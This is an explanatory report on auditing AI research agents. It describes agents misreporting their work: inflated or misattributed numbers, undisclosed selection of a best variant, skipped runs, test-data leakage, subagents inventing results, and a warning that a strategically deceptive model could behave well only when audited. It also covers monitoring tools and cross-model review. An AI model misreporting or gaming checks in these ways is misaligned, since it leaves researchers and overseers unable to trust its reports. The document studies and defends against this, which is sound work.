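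The distinction matters most when people rely on a sample of audits to judge work that nobody checks. Suppose a laboratory audits one paper in 20 and finds false claims in 2% of those it audits. If the errors are careless and the agent behaves the same way on every paper, the rate in the other papers is probably similar. If the agent deceives its readers and can tell which papers the laboratory will audit, the laboratory can infer almost nothing about the rest from the 2%. Smith and colleagues focus on strategic deception for a related reason. Developers can measure a habit such as flattery and train it away without settling whether the model means to mislead, but a model that deceives strategically may behave well during the tests meant to catch it.

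## Checks made while the work is under way

An auditor who finds that the classifier agent ran one seed instead of five can correct the sentence in the paper, but the result will still rest on one seed. If the agent had noticed during the run, it could have run the other four. Agents check their own work as they go, often several times, but they regularly approve work with gaps.

### A check that copies the mistake

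Lee and colleagues traced Claude Fable 5's missing experiments from the plan to the final review. The plan called for four families of kernels (here a kind of mathematical function), each tested with one parameter set to 6 and again at 7. The script that launched the experiments listed the four families only at 7. To find out when the experiments had finished, the agent wrote a checker that took its list of expected runs from that script. Every run on the list had produced output, so the checker reported 41 of 41 runs complete. The agent trusted that result in its later reviews and never went back to the plan.

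The checker worked as written, but it compared the finished runs with the wrong list:

finished ÷ launched = 41 ÷ 41

finished ÷ planned = 41 ÷ 45

The 45 assumes that the launch script contained nothing beyond the plan.

Repeating a check like this achieves little. Suppose an agent makes some mistake in 10% of its runs, and half of these mistakes come from a misunderstanding that its check shares. The check cannot catch those, but each time the agent uses it, it catches 90% of the others that remain. After k checks, the share of runs with an undetected mistake is:

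10% × [0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.9)ᵏ]

One check reduces the share from 10% to 5.5% and a second reduces it to 5.05%, but further checks cannot get it below 5%. A different checker that shared the misunderstanding behind only a fifth of the mistakes would reduce the share to 2.8% in one pass. This limit on repeated checks may partly explain why most submissions to *Into the Unknown* failed the integrity check even though agents were relaunched for up to five rounds.

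The Fable 5 case comes from 64 transcripts that Lee and colleagues sampled at random and read by hand. In 58 of them (91%), they found lenient self-verification, meaning the agent treated a limited check as proof of something broader or accepted a result despite evidence against it. This was much more common than the failures to fix an unmet requirement (34 transcripts) and the unauthorised cuts (21) described earlier. Many transcripts showed more than one of these behaviours.

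The 91% is the share of runs with at least one lenient check, not the share of checks that were lenient. A run with one lenient check and 20 good ones would still count, and the audit did not tally the mistakes that agents caught. A lenient check also does not always lead to a false report. In the run where GPT-5.6 Sol openly reported missing its targets, its method had beaten the baseline on one split of the data but lost when fitted to all of it. The agent's last check confirmed that its experimental records were complete but did not test whether the method worked.

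### An orchestrator told to double-check

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, offers more favourable evidence. It uses shadow evaluation, in which an agent gets the central question of a good paper that is not yet public, and that paper's authors grade what the agent writes. The study used two such papers, one on the personas that language models adopt and one on detecting when new data differ from a model's training data. In the main runs, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days per question, $3,000 of language model use and rented graphics processors.

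The main agent, or orchestrator, could delegate work to subagents and was instructed to double-check what they reported. Kirgis and colleagues reviewed the logs and found five cases in which a subagent had invented or misrepresented a result. The orchestrator had caught all five, and none reached the final drafts.

Catching five out of five misreports is encouraging but does not establish a high detection rate. An orchestrator that missed 45% of misreports would still catch five in a row about 5% of the time. The count also leaves out any misreport that both the orchestrator and the people reading the logs missed. The study had no matching run without the instruction to double-check, so it cannot show how much the instruction helped.

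The check may have worked because the orchestrator had not produced the results itself. It could compare a subagent's message with the output files, whereas Fable 5 checked its work against a list derived from that same work. The orchestrator and its subagents ran on the same model, so separating the roles may sometimes be enough without using a different model.

The agents also dropped favourable claims that their own checks did not support. The personas agent had planned to report that traits it trained into a model carried over to untrained behaviour, but it dropped this claim after an early test found no effect. Later it gave a rival method the same training budget as its own, and the comparison overturned the paper's new main claim. The other agent briefly had a favourable result that seemed to reverse its negative finding, but it still checked the statistics and found an error.

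Agents can also drop a claim without enough evidence, and a negative result needs as much verification as a reported gain, even if it looks more modest. The agents often rejected their ideas after small tests on synthetic or hand-picked data. One of the original authors called it "a huge leap" to conclude from a few failed signals that none exist. The authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

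Opus 4.8 also wrote 15 papers for *Into the Unknown*, and every one failed the integrity check. The instruction to double-check may explain some of the difference, but the two studies' checks also differed. Kirgis and colleagues looked for misrepresentation that made a conclusion more compelling, whereas the judge in *Into the Unknown* could fail a paper for an innocent mismatch.

The study covered two questions in five runs, including two pilots and one repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol. It shows that an agent can catch false reports during a long project, but it is too small to show how often this happens. It also shows that an agent can easily forget a safeguard that exists only as an instruction. Both final papers exceeded the page limit, and one of the two agents never used the paid outside review available to it. The agents were also supposed to explore for 48 hours before writing, unless a subagent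 judged that they had explored enough. The personas agent settled on a method after five hours.

### A society of 936 agents

A much larger experiment let agents check one another. The research platform alphaXiv released *A Society of AI Scientists*, by 43 authors led by Samuel Schmidgall and Rehaan Ahmad, in November 2026, according to Torres (2026) in *No. 036*, an issue of a newsletter on AI in science. Over 12 weeks, 936 agents from 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies and shared them with their code and data. People chose the topics and set the budgets, but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học*, an article by the Vietnamese news agency TTXVN, notes that the laboratories reported their own compliance, so it is uncertain how far they kept to these limits. The article adds that the study has not been peer-reviewed.

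*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes agents that kept a ledger linking 1.92 million reported numbers to the output files behind them. Other agents recomputed headline findings from saved outputs and reproduced every claim they tested. In the first laboratory to take part, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication.

Negative results earned the same credit as positive ones, and other agents cited them just as often. Only 22.6% of the studies reported that their main hypothesis was supported. Under the earlier reward formula, equal credit should reduce the incentive to overclaim, because a false claim of success earns no more than an admitted failure.

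But equal credit does not discourage weak negative results. Of 552 abstracts that reported finding no effect, 68% treated the lack of a statistically significant difference as proof that no effect existed. An agent that stops after three runs per condition will usually find no significant difference, even if there is a small real improvement.

#### The leak that the numbers did not show

In the last week, one laboratory founded a journal in which agents served as authors, editors and referees. The referees normally read only the text of a submission. When credit for the referees ran out, the editor agent instead read the code of three waiting submissions and found a serious fault in each within 15 minutes. One program looked up the answer key, another gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover, and the third replaced failed attempts with the correct answer.

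Less than two minutes after the editor posted a warning, another agent checked its own submission, found that benchmark answers had leaked into the experiment, and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

A ledger would not have exposed this fault. The 91.7% came from a real run, and recomputing it from the saved outputs would have given the same score. Someone had to read the code to find out how the model had obtained its answers. The author agent did this, but apparently only after a warning about similar faults elsewhere.

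#### Referees that read and referees that run code

The journal also tested its text-only referees on 16 flawed drafts and their corrected versions. The referees caught the flaw in 11 of the 16, but raised the same objection to 10 of the corrected versions because those disclosed the limitation. If an editor received equal numbers of flawed and corrected drafts, a draft that drew the objection would have an 11 in 21 chance, or 52%, of being flawed.

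Their criticisms were still useful as suggestions for what to test. A guest editor turned 276 of them into scripts and ran the scripts on the submitted data.

| Referee's criticism | Scripts run | Headline conclusion overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Major | 156 | 77 (49%) |
| Minor | 120 | 24 (20%) |

These are percentages of criticisms, not papers, and one paper could receive several criticisms. TTXVN describes the first row as 77 of 156 cases in which the main conclusion was reversed, which is easy to misread as half the papers being wrong. The table shows that a referee's objection can be worth testing by running code even when the objection alone is weak evidence. It doesn't show exactly how much better referees that run code are, because the two kinds of referee judged different sets of submissions.

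This also affects how to read the study's most flattering result, that agent papers scored about two points higher out of ten for experimental rigour than 202 human preprints in a blind comparison. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) summarises the study as finding that agents produce rigorous research. But the judges were two Gemini models that read only the text, and in a separate check all 21 text-only judge configurations failed to handle scrambled text properly. According to Maier, the agents' overall advantage also came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured process for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones.

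That pattern suggests the replication process mattered more than having hundreds of agents, but it does not prove it, because the laboratories could choose their own models and topics.

### Safeguards and the failures they prevent

These cases, together with the faults found in finished papers, point to six safeguards for a run. The evidence for them is uneven.

| Safeguard | Failure it is meant to prevent | Basis |
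|---|---|---|
| A plan fixed before the runs | Missing runs and goals that change after the results | Recommended and in use |
| An evaluator the agent cannot edit | Scores raised by altering or reading the test | Recommended; experiments show the harm of visible test scores |
| New seeds for the winner | A lucky best trial reported as a gain | Tested on a small scale |
| Tables generated from result files | Misattributed and mistyped numbers | Recommended and in partial use |
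| An automatic log of all attempts | Selective reporting | Recommended |
| Review by a different model | Mistakes that the agent's own checks share | In use, with limited evidence on its effect |

#### A plan fixed before the runs

A dated plan would have given Fable 5's checker a list that did not come from the launch script. Such a plan also fixes the measure of success, so an agent leaves a trace if it switches to whichever measure turned out best.

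Plans sometimes have to change for good reasons. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), a set of studies that Claude designed, ran and wrote up under a person's direction, uses numbered amendments to record each planned departure and what was known at the time. In some of the studies, the agent had to commit the amendment before taking the step it covered. The paper lists departures discovered afterwards separately, so readers can tell advance decisions from later explanations. It does not test whether this system prevents errors.

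Telling an agent to keep a plan is often not enough. *Into the Unknown* required a plan, but nearly all the submissions still had inadequate files or records. A stricter harness could block an evaluation until the plan is saved where the agent cannot change it.

#### An evaluator the agent cannot edit

The simplest arrangement is to keep the scoring program and test answers on a separate machine that accepts only the agent's finished model or predictions. The agent then cannot change the scoring or train on the answers. In the flight-delay experiment, this would have prevented the five runs from training on a file reserved for evaluation.

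Luo and colleagues found that reversing the test scores changed which experiments the software chose, which is the best evidence for hiding the scores as well. An agent that can submit without limit and see every score can still use the test set to choose among its submissions, so the evaluator should also limit submissions or withhold scores until the end.

A locked evaluator can still be flawed. Sakana AI's graphics kernels could have exploited the flaw in their evaluator even if it had been read-only. Someone other than the agent still has to test the evaluator, for example by submitting a solution known to be wrong and making sure it fails.

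#### New seeds for the winner

After choosing the best of 20 classifiers, the agent could run it and the old classifier with five new seeds each. The ten extra runs would increase the compute used by half, but their scores would have played no part in the choice. The agent should report the new average without including the score that led it to choose the classifier. If the chosen classifier's true average is 71.0%, five typical new runs will average about 71.0%, but including the original 72.1% would raise that to 71.2%.

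In Nguyen's experiments, which come closest to a direct test, two of three early leads disappeared on retesting. The retests used new tasks as well as new runs, so they were stricter than changing only the seed. The number of new runs also has to be set in advance, because otherwise an agent can keep adding seeds until the average looks good.

#### Tables generated from result files

Some agents in *Into the Unknown* already inserted computed values through macros, short commands that the typesetting software replaces with stored numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend automatic insertion but did not test whether it reduces errors. An easy first test would be to compare the error rates of inserted and typed numbers within the same papers.

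A macro prevents typing errors, but it can still point to the wrong entry. It is safer to store each number with its method, dataset, metric and seeds, and to have a program build the row and column labels from the same record. A baseline's score would then appear under the baseline's name even if the agent meant to put it elsewhere. This safeguard would still not have caught the substituted results in Claude Opus 4.8's quantum-simulation run.

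#### A log of all attempts

The harness should write this log, because an agent that forgets to mention 19 variants in its paper may also leave them out of its notes. The harness should record each run when it starts and when it ends, so that crashed and abandoned runs remain visible. The agent can then explain why it excluded a run but cannot remove the run from the log.

This differs from the society's ledger, which linked the numbers in papers to their source files. A ledger like that can be used to trace where 72.1% came from, but it doesn't list the attempts that the paper left out. Torres describes MoltJournal, an experimental preprint server for agents. It records every submission, review and decision in a public log, but only once an agent submits a paper.

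#### Review by a different model

In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, a model from another company reviewed each report. It had access to the raw records and was told to rerun the analysis, recompute the margins of error and compare every sentence with the records. That is much more than most text-only referees do. But the review was not fully independent, because some of the results ranked the reviewing model against its rivals. The paper tells readers to treat those results as self-assessed.

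A separate reviewer from the same model family offers less protection. Torres relays an account from a protein-design competition team that split its agents into a coordinator, an executor and a reviewer. The reviewer helped, but sometimes missed mistakes because the agents shared assumptions. Agents also shared blind spots in the society, where about two-thirds of them ran on Claude models. MoltJournal tries to draw its reviewers from different model families for this reason. None of these examples separates the effect of changing the model from that of giving the reviewer more access, so it is unclear which matters more.

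The agent must also respond well to the review. In the shadow evaluation, a reviewing subagent that saw only the finished paper never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds, and it found many of the faults that the human authors later raised. The main agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, which is better than inventing an ablation but does not improve a weak experiment. A text-only reviewer can encourage this response, since Zhang and colleagues found that one systematically favoured honest but narrow framings.

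Both agents also gave too much weight to their most lenient outside reviewer, which had recommended accepting early drafts. Whoever sets up a run should decide beforehand which review counts and which objections the agent must answer with a new experiment.

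## Comparing the finished report with the record of the run

Even if nobody set up these safeguards before a run, someone can still compare the agent's paper with its files afterwards. Software can now do much of this comparison, but its verdicts are easy to misread, partly because a statement it cannot confirm may still be true.

### What the paper alone gives away

Luo and colleagues measured how much access to the logs and code helps in detecting faults, compared with reading the paper alone. From research projects by Agent Laboratory and the second version of the AI Scientist, they assembled 200 cases for each of four faults, half with the fault and half without. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged whether each project had the fault, either from the paper alone or from the paper, logs and code together.

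| Fault | Correct verdicts, paper only | Correct verdicts, with logs and code | Faults found, with logs and code | False alarms, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable choice of benchmark | 57.5% | 72.5% | 87% | 42% |
| Data leakage (test data used in training) | 45.5% | 80.0% | 83% | 22% |
| Misleading choice of metric | 49.0% | 73.5% | 76% | 29% |
| Results selected by test score | 53.5% | 70.0% | 67% | 27% |
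| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% | 78% | 30% |

"Faults found" is the share of faulty projects that the model flagged, and "false alarms" is the share of sound projects that it flagged. With only the paper, the model did about as well as guessing, which would produce 50% correct verdicts. With the logs and code, it improved on all four faults, most of all on data leakage.

The design made the paper-only task especially hard. Data leakage and misleading metrics were rare or absent in the agents' own work, so Luo and colleagues added them by hand. For leakage, they changed the code so that the training set included the test set, then edited the logs to match. If the paper stayed the same, no one could have found the leak by reading it. The model received the logs and code together, so the results do not show which helped more.

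A false-alarm rate of 30% matters a lot when faults are uncommon. If 10 of 100 projects have a fault, the model would flag about eight of them, along with 27 of the 90 sound projects, so fewer than a quarter of its flags would be right. A flag from such a tool is only a reason to open the files.

A newer model still audits poorly when it has only the report. Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoveryAgent*, present a research agent that saves a structured checkpoint of every step. They tested how well an auditor running on GPT-5.6 Sol could find false claims about the agent's work. They took 50 claims from the agent's report on classifying variable stars and altered 25 of them to inflate the results. They measured the auditor's performance by F1, which combines the share of flagged claims that are false with the share of false claims found, and is 1 for a perfect audit. The auditor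 scored 0.965 with the agent's records and 0.268 with only the report. Flagging all 50 claims would have scored 0.67, so without the records the auditor must have missed most of the false ones.

The auditor did less well on two other agents whose records were less organised. One altered report gave the coverage of a dataset as 58.7% when it was 44.3%. Only three of six audits caught this, because the obvious summary file pointed to another file that held the correct value. In another report, Queen and colleagues deleted a warning that the agent had used the same validation data to choose a model and to evaluate it. All three audits missed the deletion, although the evidence was still in the record, spread over several experiments. An omission may be harder to find than an inflated number because there is nothing in the report to check against the record.

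Queen and colleagues also gave eight people an hour to find planted errors in a paper. Four had the paper and code, and only one of the 21 problems they reported matched a planted error. The other four also had the checkpoints and an AI assistant to search them, and 14 of the 33 problems they reported matched. The groups were tiny, the researchers were testing their own system, and we can't tell whether the checkpoints or the assistant made the difference. But the result suggests that releasing code is of limited use to a reviewer with only an hour to spend on a paper.

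### Tracing one number to its source

Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a narrower checker that decides whether a number in a paper belongs to the result that the sentence or table describes. It uses no language model, so it always gives the same verdict on the same files, and anyone can see which entry led to the verdict.

The checker first extracts every number in the paper that has a decimal point, a percent sign or an exponent, except those with only one significant digit, which match too many unrelated values. It stores each number in a sentence with the surrounding 160 characters, and each number in a table with its row label, column header and caption.

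Next it indexes the numbers in the agent's result files and logs, and the words that label them. It leaves out the paper, the code and the agent's notes, because a number the agent typed into its notes is not evidence that an experiment produced it.

The checker then looks for matching values. If the paper's number is v, with d decimal places, an entry with the value u matches when:

|u − v| ≤ ½ × 10⁻ᵈ

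This means u rounds to v. For percentages, the checker also tests 100 × u, so 0.721 in a file can match 72.1% in the paper.

A matching value may still belong to something else, so the checker scores how well the words agree. C is the set of words around the number in the paper, and E is the set of words in the entry's label, its line and the name of its file:

score = |C ∩ E| ÷ (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|)

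To compute the score, the checker counts the words that appear both around the claim and in the entry's label. It divides that count by the square root of the number of different words in the two sets combined, then by the square root of the number of words around the claim. Suppose nine words surround the claim, four label the entry, and three appear in both. The two sets contain ten different words, so the score is 3 ÷ (√10 × √9), or about 0.32. The checker keeps the highest score among the matching entries, ignoring raw data such as long lists of values.

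In a project with thousands of similar results, a good score can arise by accident. The checker therefore repeats the search with ten decoys, which are wrong values close to the real one. It makes them by moving the last digit up and down by 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. It then calculates:

p = (1 + number of decoys that score at least as high) ÷ 11

If none of the ten decoys scores as high as the real number, p is 1/11, or about 0.09. If at least one does, p is at least 0.18. The checker certifies a number when its score is at least 0.12 and p is no more than 0.1, so the number has to outscore all ten decoys.

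One paper reported that an entropy, a measure of how strongly two halves of a quantum system are linked, rose to 0.8749 bits. Two entries in the record of the run matched this number. The better match, a value of 0.87487 labelled "half_chain_entropy_bits", scored 0.38. None of the decoys, which ranged from 0.8739 to 0.8759, scored as high, so the checker certified the number as traceable, and human annotators agreed.

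The other worked example is the result of 0.1000 that matched 24 entries. The best match was a configuration setting with a score of 0.11, just under the threshold, so the checker did not certify the result. The annotators had labelled the number "wrong source". Alfaqeeh and colleagues fixed the threshold before anyone had labelled a number, so they could not have chosen it to agree with the labels.

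The checker skips whole numbers because most of them are counts, indices and years. In the classifier paper, it would check 72.1% but not "five seeds" or "400 epochs", the two false details. It could also mark 72.1% as correct, because the winning variant did score that in a single run, although the agent reported it as a mean.

### How far to trust the tracing

Simply searching the files for a reported value is a nearly useless check. In the labelled samples, it accepted 87% to 95% of the numbers that annotators had judged unsupported.

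The full checker certified 85 of the 211 results that the annotators had labelled, and 78 of those 85 (92%) were traceable. On papers set aside until the rules were final, 27 of the 29 certified results were traceable. The comparison of words raised the share of accepted numbers that were traceable from 77% to 92%. The decoy test did not raise it further, but it helped protect against made-up numbers by cutting the share of deliberately wrong values that the checker certified from 18.9% to 1.3%.

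Because the checker is this cautious, it settles only about 23% of the results in a paper. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore compared it with a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, which they gave the labelling guide, the passage from the paper and the three best-matching entries. The comparison covered 129 results that had not been used to tune any of the methods, and 94 of them were traceable.

| Method | Results accepted | Accepted results that were traceable | Share of the 94 traceable results accepted |
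|---|---|---|---|
| Search for the value | 127 | 94 (74%) | 100% |
| Checker | 57 | 51 (89%) | 54% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 102 | 91 (89%) | 97% |
| Checker and Opus 5.5 both accept | 52 | 51 (98%) | 54% |

Across all 211 results, Opus 5.5 accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the checker accepted seven. The model still looks like the better tool here, because it accepted nearly all the traceable results and was right as often as the checker, but its weakness is harder to see when most numbers in the sample are sound. Its approval would be much less reliable in a paper full of misattributed numbers. The model also relied on the checker to find the three entries it looked at.

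A result that the checker does not certify is more likely to be sound than not. The annotators found a proper source for 80 of the 126 uncertified results, so counting every uncertified result as false would have wrongly accused the agent in almost two-thirds of these cases. The checker missed some sources because the sentence contained several numbers, which diluted the overlap of words. It missed others because neighbouring results had nearly identical labels, or because an unrelated log line happened to score higher than the right entry.

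Traceability also affects comparisons between agents. Alfaqeeh and colleagues ran the checker on 99 submissions to *Into the Unknown*. It certified 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers, 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's, and between 8% and 17% for each of the other seven agents. They attribute the gap to how traceable the numbers are, arguing that the checker finds traceable numbers about equally well for every agent (50% of the traceable numbers for Sol and 49% for the rest).

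Those two percentages do not establish that. The researchers drew about 40% of their labelled sample from certified numbers in every paper, which brings the percentages closer together whatever their true values. On the set-aside papers, the checker certified an average of only a third of traceable numbers. At that rate it could not certify 76% of all the numbers in a paper, so it must find the right entries more easily in Astra's files. Clearly labelled files are good in themselves, but the other agents' numbers are probably not as badly sourced as the gap implies. Astra's figure also comes from just four papers.

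A model's score can depend heavily on which check is used. Claude Opus 5.5's papers met about 93% of the judge's integrity criteria in this sample, but the checker certified only 14% of their numbers. The judge had only about 2.4 criteria per paper on whether numbers could be traced, so it looked mainly at headline results. Opus 5.5 may report those more carefully than its other results, but it also puts many numbers in each sentence, which lowers the checker's scores.

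### Two judges, two pass rates

Claude Opus 5.5 regraded 30 of the *Into the Unknown* submissions with the same prompt and criteria as Astra. It passed 12 of them on integrity, while Astra had passed six. Opus passed seven papers that Astra had failed and failed one that Astra had passed.

Both judges graded consistently. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a judge repeat its gradings, it reached the same verdict on at least 93% of the criteria. The two judges agreed on about 81% of the integrity criteria.

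| Developer of the agent | Papers | Criteria failed, judged by Astra | Criteria failed, judged by Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | 3.5% | 1.3% |
| Anthropic | 13 | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| Developers of open-weight models | 9 | 27.6% | 23.9% |

Averaged over the 30 papers, Astra failed about 16% of the criteria and Opus 5.5 about 11%. This five-point difference doubled the number of passes because a single failed criterion fails the whole paper. Small disagreements over borderline criteria can therefore change a pass rate substantially.

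The benchmark's total of 21 passes out of 135 is best read as specific to these agents and this judge. The ranking seems more reliable, since both judges put the three groups in the same order, but 30 papers are too few to confirm it. Opus 5.5 was most lenient towards Anthropic's agents in absolute terms. This might be favouritism, but the difference between groups could easily be chance. The judges also ran in different software with different access to files, so the model may not be the cause at all. Nobody has checked the disagreements to see which judge was right more often.

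### Checking the method as well as the numbers

A reported number can come from the right run even if that run used a different method from the one described in the paper. Shen and colleagues built an auditing tool, ReAgent, that checks both the numbers and the method. It turns each claim in a report into a structured "claim contract" listing the method's components, datasets, settings, metric and reported result. It then finds the corresponding code, reads it for discrepancies, and runs the relevant experiment. The tool may fix a file path or an installation problem but may not change the method. FabScore also reads and runs code, but it starts from individual numbers.

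Shen and colleagues tried ReAgent on 188 projects released by AutoSOTA, an automated research system. They excluded 92, 79 because a dataset or saved model was missing, ten because there was no code and three because there was no report. They audited the other 96 by hand, with language models suggesting possible faults, to create a standard for testing ReAgent.

In 28 of the 96 projects, the report and the code disagreed. Ten used a method that differed substantially from the description, seven let test data or labels leak into development, and only one had hard-coded results. The reported scores were reproducible in 33 projects, but eight of those were among the 28 with a discrepancy. That leaves 25 projects, about a quarter of those audited, with reproducible scores and no discrepancy. Many of the others failed for practical reasons such as missing files and broken evaluation scripts, so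 not all of them were misreported.

ReAgent's verdicts from reading the code matched the manual audit on 75 of the 96 projects, or 78%. OpenAI's Codex, with the same files and the same underlying model, matched it on 40. A tool that labeled every project consistent would have matched it on 68, only seven fewer than ReAgent. The published rates imply that ReAgent found 23 of the 28 inconsistent projects and wrongly flagged 16 others. An adapted version of Luo and colleagues' auditor found all 28 but flagged 94 projects in total. Eight projects had reproducible scores but a discrepancy between report and code. A rerun alone would have passed all eight, while ReAgent caught seven by reading the code.

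Other auditors read the log of the run from start to finish. *RIDAR* (Siow, Xin and colleagues, 2026) divides this work between two models from different companies. An analyser running on GLM-5.3 goes through the log piece by piece, keeps notes on the task's goals, limits and results, and lists possible violations, each with the log lines that support it. A verifier running on GPT-5.6 Sol checks each possible violation against those lines and looks for anything the analyser missed. Ordinary software makes sure that the analyser has covered the whole log and that the cited lines and figures exist.

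Seventeen experienced AI researchers annotated 60 runs. RIDAR found 83% of the violations they marked, and 87% of its findings matched one of their annotations. It was less reliable at naming the type of violation. Siow and colleagues then applied it to 300 runs by six agents on 50 tasks and got 3,964 findings, with at least one in all but one of the runs. If its precision was the same on these runs, roughly 500 of the findings are wrong. Exaggerated contributions and descriptions that the record contradicts were the two most common types and together made up 58% of the findings. This fits the audits of finished papers, where misdescribed work was also far more common than invented work.

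Siow and colleagues also ran a version of the analyser during the work and passed its findings to the agent. The average number of violations remaining at the end of a run fell from 14.9 to 9.4. But the same analyser model helped count the remaining violations, so some of the improvement may come from agents learning to pass that model's checks.

### Records made for checking

Most of these tools have to infer which entry in the files a sentence refers to. An agent could make this unnecessary by recording the link when it writes the sentence. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (Yin, Du and colleagues, 2026) proposes a format for this. Ordinary logs list each model or tool call in order, which helps a programmer find a crash, but a reviewer still has to work out which call produced a given result.

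In the proposed format, each claim is a separate record with its own identifier. Suppose an agent writes that a new method improves accuracy by 4.2 percentage points. The system has already registered the experiment log and the draft, each with a hash, which is a short code computed from the file's contents that changes if anyone edits the file. The system extracts the sentence from the draft as a claim and links it to the row and value in the log. A program then compares the claim with that value. If the logged gain is smaller, the program marks the claim "unsupported" and records both values. A reviewer can then search for all the unsupported claims in the final paper without reading thousands of log entries.

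Yin and colleagues would also keep discarded candidates, failed replications and human interventions in the record. Nobody could delete an entry, and corrections would be added as new entries. If a laboratory had to hide confidential data, the entry would remain with its contents removed, so a reviewer could tell private evidence from missing evidence. This format would make it much harder for an agent to leave 19 classifier variants undisclosed.

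Yin and colleagues have not built or tested this design. *Paper Pilot* (2026) describes a similar scheme, also unimplemented, in which every reported number links to the code version, data, seed, software environment and logs behind it. Both schemes would move some of the risk of error to the links. An agent that mistakes the baseline's score for its own could link its claim to the baseline's entry, and a program that compares only the values would approve the claim. The result for DiscoveryAgent's checkpoints is the best evidence so far that organised records help an auditor, although those records do not link individual claims to evidence in this way.

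### Auditing the classifier paper

A person with the agent's files can audit the invented classifier paper in five steps. The quick steps come first because they may make the slow one unnecessary.

1. List the claims. The line "72.1%, mean of five seeds, 400 epochs" contains a score, a statement that it is an average, a number of runs and a length of training. The paper also claims that the new classifier beats the old one's 71.0%. Two further claims are unstated, but most readers would assume them: that the agent did not pick this variant from a large batch, and that the test data played no part in choosing it.

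2. Find the run behind each result. The auditor writes down the file, line and run identifier for every number, and leaves the space empty when there is none. The score of 72.1% leads to one entry in the results file, with one seed. No other entry is for the same variant, so the score cannot be a mean of five.

3. Compare the settings. The training log ends at epoch 320. The auditor should also check how long the old classifier trained, which data the final evaluation used, and whether the code that ran contains the change the paper describes.

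4. Count the trials. The results file has 20 entries and the paper mentions one. The auditor should compare the 20 with the harness's list of jobs, since the agent may have overwritten or deleted results. If the harness started 26 jobs, the other six need an explanation. The best of 20 useless variants would be expected to lead by about 0.93 points, so most of the reported 1.1 could be luck.

5. Rerun the headline result. The auditor trains the new and old classifiers five times each with new seeds, for 320 epochs, because that is what the agent ran. The original 72.1% stays out of the average.

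The second step is easier if a paper's authors do part of it. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes a checklist in which authors fill in one row for every experimental figure or table in the main text, showing how to produce it from the code. An agent examines the code, runs what it can and drafts requests for clarification or repair. A human reviewer must approve each request before it goes to the authors, which should filter out some false alarms.

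In the third step, the auditor has to use the run log, not the configuration file. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) reports a check that compared the parameter values in an AI-written report with the source configuration and found no substantive mismatch. Such a check is worth doing, but the classifier paper's planned 400 epochs would pass it.

Suppose the reruns average 71.2% for the new classifier and 71.0% for the old. With a standard deviation of 0.5 points between runs, the standard error of the difference is:

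0.5 × √(1/5 + 1/5) ≈ 0.32 points

The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from about −0.5 to 0.9 points. This excludes the claimed 1.1 but includes zero, so the new classifier could be slightly better than the old one, slightly worse or no different. The auditor could replace the agent's line with "71.2%, mean of five new seeds, 320 epochs; variant chosen as the best of 20", and add that the difference from the old classifier is within the noise.

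### Where the audit stops

An auditor can't carry out the third and fourth steps without logs. Only 38% of the systems that Ding and colleagues surveyed released seeds or execution traces, and fewer may have released traces, since either one counted. Most systems do release their code, but with only the code, an auditor of the classifier paper would see the planned 400 epochs and might find no sign of the 19 other variants. Luo and colleagues want journals and conferences to require logs and code with every AI-generated paper. Until they do, an auditor who lacks the logs needed to check a claim should record it as impossible to check rather than false.

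Logs can also be incomplete or wrong. A log that the agent wrote is weaker evidence than one the harness wrote, and a log that someone could have edited afterwards is weaker still.

Rerunning an experiment can take hours. The median run in *Into the Unknown* took between 1.3 and 19.5 hours, depending on the agent, and one repeat gives little information about noise. Simplified reruns are faster but can lead to wrong conclusions. In one of the AutoSOTA projects, the agent reported that a score had risen from 99.31 to 99.42. Codex tried a simplified version to save computing time and wrongly concluded that nobody could verify the improvement, while ReAgent ran the official evaluation and got 99.42. Even reading the files can take too long. Alfaqeeh and colleagues' checker, which runs no experiments, could not finish 15 submissions within its time limit because their result files were so large.

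A traceable number can also be scientifically worthless. For example, the society's agent reached 91.7% accuracy because of leaked benchmark answers. An auditor who reads the code may find a leak, but only someone who knows the field can judge whether an experiment was worth doing or whether the agent's interpretation of the result is correct.
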